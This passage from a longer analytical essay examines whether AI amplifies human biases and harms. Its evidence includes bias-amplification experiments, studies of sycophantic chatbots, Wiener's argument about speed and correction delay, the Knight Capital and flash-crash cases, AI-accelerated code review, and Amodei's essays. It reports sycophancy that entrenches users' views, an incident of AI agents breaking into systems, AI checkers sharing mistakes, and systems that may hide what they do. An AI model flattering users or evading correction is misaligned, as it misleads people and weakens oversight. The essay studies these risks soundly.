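Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four different sets of labels:

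| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

Three of the four training sets had the same lean, and the network enlarged it only where the labels were inconsistent or often wrong. When 97 percent of the labels were correct, the network could do well by looking at the faces and had little to gain from guessing the majority answer. The participants' answers fell between the accurate labels and the noisy ones. If a group of faces was clearly happy, most people would have called it happy, and the network could learn to do the same. If the group was nearly balanced, the faces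 gave little guidance, and the network could follow the slight human lean every time.

The same thing could happen at a bank that trains a program on its loan officers' decisions. Suppose the officers refused 53 percent of applicants from one part of town, for reasons unrelated to anything in the records. The program's most accurate prediction for every applicant from there would be a refusal, so letting it decide would reduce their chance of getting a loan from 47 percent to zero.

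The program exaggerates the officers' bias because it has to give a single answer. A program that reported a 53 percent chance of refusal would describe the officers accurately. The bank's managers could avoid this exaggeration by asking for the probability and not treating everything above 50 percent as a no, but the officers' original 3-point bias would remain.

### When the machine is right

The same researchers also found that AI can improve people's judgement. They asked 120 people to watch 100 moving dots for one second and estimate what percentage moved to the right. The participants worked with three programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made large random errors in both directions. Again, people gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

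With the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased program, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In follow-up experiments where people spent longer with a single program, the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points and the biased one raised their overestimate to 5.0. Both effects grew with time. On a common scale, the two effects in the main experiment were about the same size, but participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

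This gives some support to the symmetry claim, since people learned about as much from a good adviser as from a bad one. But the researchers had programmed the good adviser with the right answers, so it did not amplify anything the participants already did well. A company that trains a model on people's opinions about job applicants or political leaders has no list of right answers to give it.

Giving the majority answer can also enlarge something good in human data, because a network that learns what most people would answer can leave out many of their random slips. In the face experiment, the participants were right 63 percent of the time and the network that learned from them 66 percent. With only 300 test sets, a gap that small could be chance, but the principle is sound. The same network can therefore be both more accurate and more biased than the people it learned from.

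### Stereotypes can shrink as well as grow

Glickman and Sharot also tested the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the pictures showed white men, although men of all races make up 44 percent of financial managers in the United States. They asked people to choose which of six faces, differing in race and sex, most likely belonged to a financial manager. People chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent of the time after seeing them, three at a time for a second and a half. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns barely changed.

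An AI system can also counteract a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at the faces of young white men and women they didn't know and picked the character traits that seemed to fit. Other people had already rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or with women. Every group began by choosing somewhat more "male" traits for men and "female" traits for women.

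The participants then repeated the task with advice they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the recommended traits themselves and used no AI. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of each person using traits the researchers supplied.

People's choices became more stereotyped when the advice fitted the stereotypes. When it contradicted them, the original bias reversed, and people chose more "female" traits for men than for women. In the second experiment, with 191 participants, the groups given the two kinds of advice ended up 2.6 standard deviations apart, a very large difference. Neutral descriptions eliminated the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 no longer had to use the supplied traits word for word.

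Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice that challenges stereotypes. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46 percent as much bias as the advice when it was stereotyped, but only 29 percent as much when it went against the stereotype. If this were a general rule, it would weaken the symmetry claim, because existing prejudices would be easier to enlarge than to reduce.

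However, these percentages measure where people finished, not how far they moved. Everyone started with some bias in the stereotyped direction, so people who received the opposite advice had further to move. If the starting bias was more than about 8.5 percent of the bias in the advice, the opposite advice moved people more. The difference was also smaller with GPT-3.5's written descriptions (51 percent and 45 percent in the third experiment) and could have been due to chance.

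The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology only magnifies what people bring to it. These participants started with a mild stereotype and ended with its opposite because someone had designed the advice that way. But they could see the advice while they chose, so some may simply have gone along with it. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants' answers changed even when they gave them before seeing the machine's, which is better evidence that they had learned something.

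### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. A chatbot that agrees with them too readily is called sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models and how it affects users.

The researchers counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The researchers' chart labels this a difference from the human rate, so it appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 percent.

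Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models' answers sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the writer's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

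To find out whether such replies matter, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would have blamed them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to support them or to disagree with them.

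People who received support were more convinced that they were right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined disputes and by 25 percent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined disputes and by 10 percent in the real ones. On a seven-point scale, the differences in the real disputes were about one point for conviction and half a point for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support.

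The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have had similar intentions and abilities, and the difference in their attitudes came from the chatbots' design. This is strong evidence that a chatbot is not a neutral magnifier. Someone in a quarrel may want both to be right and to make peace, and the supportive chatbot strengthened the first wish and weakened the second. This may be because its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

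The experiments compared support only with criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from support making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues add that they chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, where people's views could change. The results might differ for a conflict such as a bitter divorce.

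People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the AI label did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement. In the face experiment, the AI label made people more likely to defer to the advice. Perhaps people who judge faces at a glance can rely on little except their adviser's reputation, while people who read a sympathetic argument can be persuaded by the argument itself.

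Users' liking for agreement can also influence how companies build the next model. Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the same chatbot again. Models trained on users' ratings will therefore tend to become more flattering. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits their account, but their experiments measured users' preferences, not how training on those preferences changes a model.

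### A faster and more capable machine

None of these researchers varied how fast the machine worked, so their results do not show whether speed alone strengthens amplification. They give some reasons to expect a more capable machine to behave differently, but the reasons conflict.

A machine that was better at reading faces would need to rely less on the majority answer, so it might exaggerate less. But if its makers still trained it to match people's answers, it would do best by predicting the majority answer for each set of faces, which on close calls would still be "more sad". More ability removes the human bias only if the makers can also train the machine on the truth. They can often do this in mathematics or engineering, but not for the political questions on which Buyl and colleagues found such different answers, because people disagree there about values as well as facts.

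Deference could make matters worse. People gave way to the network in a third of disagreements, although it was right only two-thirds of the time. They would presumably give way more often to a system that had an excellent record or was very persuasive. This would usually be sensible, and their judgement would improve as it did with the accurate program, but fewer people would object when the system was wrong.

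All of the experiments also ended with a person's judgement. A very fast system might act on its own conclusions without influencing anybody, and then only the step from human data to machine answer would matter. A system clever enough to develop aims that no person had would be even less like the networks and chatbots tested, which could exaggerate human tendencies but had no opportunity to form new aims and act on them.

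The experiments were also short. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the learned bias lasts. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. Since participants chose their own hours, loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Hopkins and colleagues call for longer studies by independent researchers.

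An experiment with a few hundred people also can't show what happens when much of a population consults the same few systems. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies in which AI improved individuals' work but made the group's work more alike. They expect the work to be less alike if people use a variety of models and ask in different ways. Nobody has yet studied what happens when companies train new models on the writing and decisions of people already influenced by earlier models.

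## What does speed add?

The experiments on bias leave open whether speed matters in itself, but Wiener thought it did. His argument, from the same 1960 article as his account of the checkers program, applies even to a machine that does not learn, has no aims of its own and is no more intelligent than a person.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener accepted that people might in principle eventually understand how any machine they built behaves, but he worried that they could understand it too late. Computers already did some narrow tasks far faster than people, and a person might not work out how a machine had done its job until long after it had finished. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and stop.

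People control things through feedback, using information about the result of one action to guide the next. A driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel a little, and looks again, rather than planning every turn before she sets off. This requires both the power to act and information that arrives in time. Wiener illustrated the difference by comparing a paralysed patient, who cannot move his muscles, with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The second patient's muscles work, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his legs are. The supervisor of a very fast machine may have a similar problem, because he can have a working off switch and still not know when to press it.

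If the machine works through its data faster than the supervisor can follow, it may do something irreversible before he understands what is happening. He then can't correct it in time, so he must give it the right purpose before he starts it. This is why Wiener warned against purposes that only resemble what people want.

His business example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it to produce as much as possible. The factory works as programmed, but the owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

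News of weak sales took six months to reach the owner in this story, a delay that had little to do with the machine. A slow factory would have had the same delay but far fewer surplus bottles. The owner could also have avoided ruin without giving the machine a better purpose, by adding a rule that stops the line when the warehouse is full. That rule needs no forecast of demand. Wiener's conclusion that the purpose must be right at the start therefore holds only where people can neither intervene in time nor limit beforehand how much the machine can do.

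### A small model

The correction delay is the time between a system's first wrong action and the moment when people notice it and can stop or undo it. A simple formula, meant as an illustration and not a measurement, shows how the delay combines with speed:

wrong actions before correction = actions per hour × speed factor × share wrong × correction delay

Suppose a system takes one action an hour at human speed, 1 percent of its actions are wrong, and people need 24 hours to correct it. On average, it takes 0.24 further wrong actions during the delay. At 100 times human speed, it takes 24 further wrong actions. If ten wrong actions do permanent damage, such as driving away a firm's customers, only the fast system causes it. To get back to 0.24, its operators would have to correct it within about 14 minutes or reduce its error rate to 1 in 10,000.

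Speed multiplies the right actions by the same factor, from about 24 a day to almost 2,400, so there are still 99 right actions for each wrong one. But when the system acts too fast for its supervisors to correct it, the wrong actions do more harm, while the right ones are unaffected because they didn't need correcting. This is a reason to doubt the symmetry claim even for a machine with no tendency towards harm.

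The model assumes that the delay is a fixed number of hours, but people may instead notice a problem after a certain number of complaints, however quickly those arrive. If a firm notices after the fifth wrong action at either speed, both systems do the same damage before anyone notices, but the fast one does more during the repair. If the repair takes a day, the slow system ends up with about five wrong actions and the fast one with 29. The model also treats each action as a separate risk, although a fault in a program usually makes it wrong in the same way every time.

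### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

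The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code but missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

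It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A clerk making the same mistake at a rate of one surplus trade a minute would have placed 45. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time, but they did not know what was wrong. Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not block orders, and because the account held trades from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. They then tried removing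 the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but removing the code caused them to run Power Peg too.

Knight's failure closely resembles that of Wiener's patient with ataxia, but Wiener's remedy would not have helped, because the program's purpose was sound. The SEC thought that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the disaster. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have made it smaller. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

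At Knight Capital, speed amplified ordinary carelessness. There was no comparable good for it to amplify, though the SEC noted that some other investors got better prices because of the mistaken trades.

### A five-second pause

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index suddenly fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered about two-thirds of the loss by the end of the day. The official explanation of this "flash crash", the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out almost five months later. The CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

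At 2.32 p.m., when the market was already nervous about Greece's debts, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. It set its program to keep sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier one of this size had taken more than five hours, according to the finding summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

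The investor's program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. Volume would have been a fair guide on an ordinary day, but high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes figures showing that in about 15 seconds after 2.45 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume rose although there were few real buyers, so the program sold faster. The program's rule was the kind of imitation of a purpose that Wiener had warned about.

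Then the exchange's computers stopped trading the contracts for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. CME Group, which runs the exchange, points out that share prices had moved almost exactly with the futures until that moment, but shares had no such pause and kept falling. The company was defending its own system, but the comparison is still informative.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants disputed the official account and denied that the large sale caused the crash. One of them, Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex, called the sale a red herring. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The disagreement supports Wiener, since experts spent months studying an event that lasted minutes and still could not agree on its cause.

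But the pause did not depend on anybody understanding the cause, although Wiener had written that people's understanding must keep up with a machine if they are to prevent disaster. The exchange needed only a rule to halt trading after a sharp enough fall, and a machine could apply that rule as fast as other machines could trade.

After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares. Market-wide halts also stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, with further triggers at 13 and 20 percent. An industry review by the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The pandemic, not a runaway program, caused the falls that triggered those halts, so the review is better evidence that automatic halts are safe than that they stop machine errors.

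### When AI writes code faster than people check it

A fault in a program can stay hidden for months, so software companies have relied on people to check new code before accepting it. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this step at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

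AI may not have caused all of that rise. The researchers compared the change in each developer after he or she began using AI with the change over the same months in colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase. Other methods gave smaller estimates, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

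The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and because the total had tripled, the number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half were still approved without comment. AI programs took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

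Wiener's argument implies that damage should have followed, but the researchers did not find it. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and AI-written code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. In the model's terms, speed rose but the share of wrong actions did not. The number of reversals per developer still rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues say this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out slower damage. Code that is hard to maintain might cause no trouble for years, and a company that checks less carefully will also find fewer faulty changes to undo.

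*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence on human attention from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, which suggests that people were paying less attention to all code, not only to code written by AI. People usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. A few very active contributors may therefore account for the gap.

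Studies disagree about whether AI-written code waits longer for approval. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written code took about 20 percent longer to get from a person's first review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people accepted the work of AI agents faster, on average, than that of humans, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower and easier to check. At the company in He's study, the AI-written changes were larger than the others.

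### From code to finished software

If people remain a necessary step, a faster machine may add little to the final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare how three generations of AI tools affected the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the rise to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

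The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate that AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort in producing software, so extra code achieves little without more human work.

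As a rough example, suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times faster, the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release about 77. The developer can then finish about 30 percent more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take 64 hours.

Human bottlenecks slow good and bad software alike, and they give people time to find mistakes. But they protect people only as long as someone is willing to accept the delay. When He's company had too many pull requests, it let more of them through without a human reading them.

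### What the physical world and institutions slow down

Many of AI's hoped-for benefits depend on steps that are much slower than reviewing code. In his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei points out that cells and animals take time to grow, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and laws and habits limit what AI can do. He guessed that millions of AIs, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a speedup of about tenfold.

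Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in America or Europe. A machine that found the drug in days would not by itself shorten that wait.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the argument further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them. They expect safety rules and caution to slow adoption further in fields where mistakes can kill.

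The software studies partly support them. The company in He's study paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted, and it still took ten months to reach its target. AI raised output by 44 percent in newer code collections but by only about 12 percent in those started before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. If adoption is uneven inside one enthusiastic software company, it will probably be slower in hospitals and courts. But ten months is much shorter than the decades electricity took.

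The limits on speed also don't apply to every harm. A new drug needs trials, a factory and a doctor who will prescribe it, but Knight's faulty program needed only a connection to the stock exchanges, which it already had. A computer attack doesn't depend on its victims adopting anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some digital harms will therefore probably arrive before many of the physical benefits.

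Not all digital harm is hard to undo, however. Sumner's team patched its 19 regressions, and a bank can sometimes cancel a mistaken transfer, but nobody can make stolen secrets secret again. Some digital benefits, such as translations and repairs to faulty software, also need no regulator's approval. How soon an effect arrives therefore depends less on whether it is good or harmful than on whether a machine can produce it alone or needs people's cooperation.

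Slow institutions can also lengthen the correction delay. Amodei notes that Congress may take several years to act, while in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Slow institutions can delay useful drugs as well as necessary laws. In fields such as medicine, he worries more that regulators will hold up the benefits than that they will miss the risks.

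### Fast machines as overseers

Having machines do the checking could shorten the delay. In the earlier example, if a checker caught every mistake within six minutes, the fast system would take an average of 0.1 wrong actions before correction, fewer than the slow system under human supervision. Even an imperfect checker could help a lot. If it caught nine mistakes in ten and people found the rest after a day, 2.4 wrong actions would get through in that day, well below the ten that do permanent damage.

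That calculation assumes the checker misses mistakes at random. If both machines learned from the same data, the checker may accept the same kind of mistake the other machine makes, in which case all 24 get through. In the Bun port, copies of Claude checked one another's code, and 19 known regressions still reached users. The comparison is imperfect because human reviewers would have missed some faults too.

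Programmers seem to know that AI reviewers need checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89 percent of developers checked whether AI comments on code they were reviewing were valid. Between 39 and 46 percent used AI to draft comments that a person then dealt with, and between 13 and 23 percent let it write them on its own. The study's interviews suggest that developers turn to AI when they have too many pull requests to review. Heavy use of AI review may therefore reflect overload as much as relieve it, and the study does not support the idea that AI review removes the problem.

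The exchange's five-second pause avoided the problem of shared mistakes because it reacted to a price and did not judge whether a trade was sensible. Simple limits like this suit harms that show up quickly in a number, such as money lost, messages sent or files deleted. They are of little use against bad advice or a subtle fault in a program, which a person or machine has to understand the work to detect.

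Automatic halts also lose work, and the loss grows with the machine's speed. When a system works at 100 times human speed, a false alarm that stops it for an hour loses what a person would do in 100 hours. After a few false alarms, its owners will be tempted to loosen the limit, and they may be right to do so if most alarms were false.

### Slowing down

If people cannot correct a machine any faster, they can limit its speed instead. At 41 times human speed, the system in the example stays just below ten wrong actions a day and still does 41 times as much good work as it did at human speed. If its operators halve the correction delay to 12 hours, they can safely raise the limit to about 83 times human speed.

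The proposals of 2026 are mainly about another kind of speed, the pace at which companies develop and release more capable models. The reasoning is similar, because each new model can bring faults that people need time to find. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. Some mistakes would then be corrected before a release could multiply them.

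His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators could shorten the correction delay, but they would not slow development unless someone acted on what they found. Coordination could slow development directly, but it is much harder to achieve, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't. Amodei has an interest here, because rules that hold back every company could protect those already ahead, though the rules would also bind Anthropic.

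Slowing down also delays the good that the machines would have done, and in medicine that delay could lead to deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict the development of AI. In the example, this means raising the number of wrong actions at which permanent damage begins. If that number were 30 instead of ten, the system could run at 100 times human speed with a full day's delay. Backups and spare capacity raise the number for many digital harms, but they would not help much against a new disease.

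Wiener's more general reason for caution was that a scientist sees only a small part of where his work is leading, because science develops over many decades. He called it naive to assume that people always do better by using new powers sooner. But a slower pace helps only if people use the extra time to improve their checks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers aimed from the start to double the number of pull requests from each engineer. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

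## Are the hopeful and the fearful scenarios mirror images?

Slowing a machine down delays both its benefits and its harms, which makes the two look symmetrical. People who write about AI often treat them as a pair of possible futures that the same machine could bring about, and Amodei has written a long essay about each.

### Two essays by one author

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, sketches a world with powerful AI in which everything goes right. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel, is about what could go wrong. Several hopes in the earlier essay have a counterpart in the later one that relies on the same ability:

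| What the AI can do | Hopeful use (2024) | Harmful use (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology at the level of the best scientists | Prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease | Talk an ordinary person through making a biological weapon |
| Get to know one person very well | Coach people to be at their best | Shape all of a person's opinions over several years |
| Plan political strategy | Help dissidents to weaken a dictator | Help a dictator to seize more power |
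| Make sense of masses of messy information | Fairer courts and better public services | A list of everyone who disagrees with the government |
| Do most economic work | Growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries | Mass unemployment, and personal fortunes in the trillions |

Both columns rest on the same premises. In both essays, Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, though it might take much longer, and that it could speed up science about tenfold. He also thinks nobody can stop it. In 2024 he wrote that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable, and in January 2026 he called even slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking companies to coordinate on the pace of development.

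Which column comes true depends mainly on whether the machines' goals fit with people's and on who controls the machines. In the hopeful essay, Amodei assumes that the goals are acceptable and leaves other cases to discussions of risk. In the fearful one, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing and asks whether they are hostile, whether terrorists could use them, and whether a dictator built the country.

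Amodei's hopeful and fearful futures are only partly mirror images. He expects AI by its nature to favour health and the relief of poverty. A researcher looking for a malaria vaccine, for example, has no equally clever opponent. But he sees no strong reason why AI should favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. A dissident with an AI adviser may face a dictator who has one too. Even when he is hopeful, Amodei does not assume that the right people will be in control.

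Amodei ends the fearful essay by writing that the outcome will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". Nobody can measure these in advance, so the statement is more an encouragement than a premise.

### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil wrote an older pair of texts. In 1998 Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil, an inventor, in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people gained near immortality by merging with machines. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment" in *Why the future doesn't need us*, meaning giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Kurzweil (2000) replied six months later in *Promise and Peril*.

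Kurzweil and Joy agreed about most of the facts. Both expected machines to match human intelligence, and Joy thought the computing power for it would exist by about 2030. They expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) to cure diseases and lengthen life. They also feared that engineered germs or tiny robots could copy themselves out of control, and that a small group could soon do damage that had once required a state. Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible.

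Both also found some truth in the writings of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was Kaczynski's description of people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer turn them off. In his reply, Kurzweil quoted and agreed with another passage, in which Kaczynski claimed that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Kaczynski therefore wanted people to give up technology altogether, but Kurzweil thought the good parts were larger and so opposed giving up whole fields of it.

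Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how much technology people should give up. Kurzweil accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on devices that can copy themselves in nature, but he thought banning a whole field would drive the work underground, into the hands of less responsible people. Joy had already answered such doubts with the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for other countries. They also disagreed about the offence-defence balance, or whether defences could keep up with attacks.

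Joy quotes Kurzweil, an optimist, as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", though that could mean anything from 51 percent to near certainty. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and still finds it too pessimistic, but he quotes it at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* and calls the issues it raised "surprisingly prescient".

### What would follow from symmetry

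If the same power can produce either future, no one can tell from its size alone which to expect. Someone who learns that AI will think 100 times faster than people, rather than ten, learns that more is at stake but gains no new reason to be hopeful or afraid.

A simple formula makes the same point. If AI has a chance *p* of bringing a gain of size *V*, and otherwise brings a loss of the same size, then:

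expected value = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* = (2*p* − 1)*V*

The expected value is the average result over many such gambles. With a 75 percent chance of success, it is +5 when *V* is 10 and +50 when *V* is 100. With a 25 percent chance, it is −5 and −50 respectively. More power increases the size of the expected gain or loss, but only *p* determines which of the two it is.

On this view, arguing from AI's enormous power to paradise is as mistaken as arguing from it to doom. Amodei comes close to saying this when he rejects prophecies of salvation and of doom for basically the same reasons. Both prophecies could also fail if AI turns out to be a normal technology that spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *V* would then be smaller in both directions, at least for a long time.

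The formula assumes that *p* does not depend on power, which is doubtful. Amodei thinks that faults from training are especially likely to matter when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the systems can then do many new things, including hiding what they do. A weak system with bad goals may never have an opportunity to act on them. But a more capable system might help people find such faults. The symmetry argument does not show whether power raises or lowers *p*, so that has to be settled with evidence.

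The formula also assumes that the loss is no larger than the gain.

### Losses that last

A cure delayed from 2035 to 2045 still helps everyone alive from then on, but if a disaster destroys civilisation in 2035, no better decision in 2045 can restore it. Joy cites Churchill's remark that Americans always do the right thing once they have examined every alternative, and warns that with these technologies, waiting that long may mean losing the chance to do it at all.

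A good future may also need many things to go right. Amodei lists five kinds of danger: machines with harmful aims of their own, mass destruction by small groups, the seizure of power, economic disruption, and side effects of rapid progress. If people had a 95 percent chance of overcoming each, and the chances were independent, they would have a 77 percent chance of overcoming all five. At 90 percent each, the chance would be 59 percent.

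The real dangers are not independent. As Amodei points out, reducing one can increase another. If democracies take time to make AI safe, autocracies may overtake them. Surveillance that stops terrorists can also support tyranny. These trade-offs could make the true figure lower, but a competent government might deal well with all five dangers, which would make it higher. A country can also recover from some of the failures, such as a period of mass unemployment.

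Deliberate destruction is different because one success could be enough. Amodei writes that a wish to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare, but it "only has to materialize once". If AI enabled ten million people to release a plague, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 63 percent.

But one success can also be enough to do good. Scientists need to invent a vaccine only once, and then others can copy it. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. The two cases still differ, because a large enough disaster kills the people who would have used all the earlier discoveries, while a new discovery adds to what people already have.

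### Values that nobody can change

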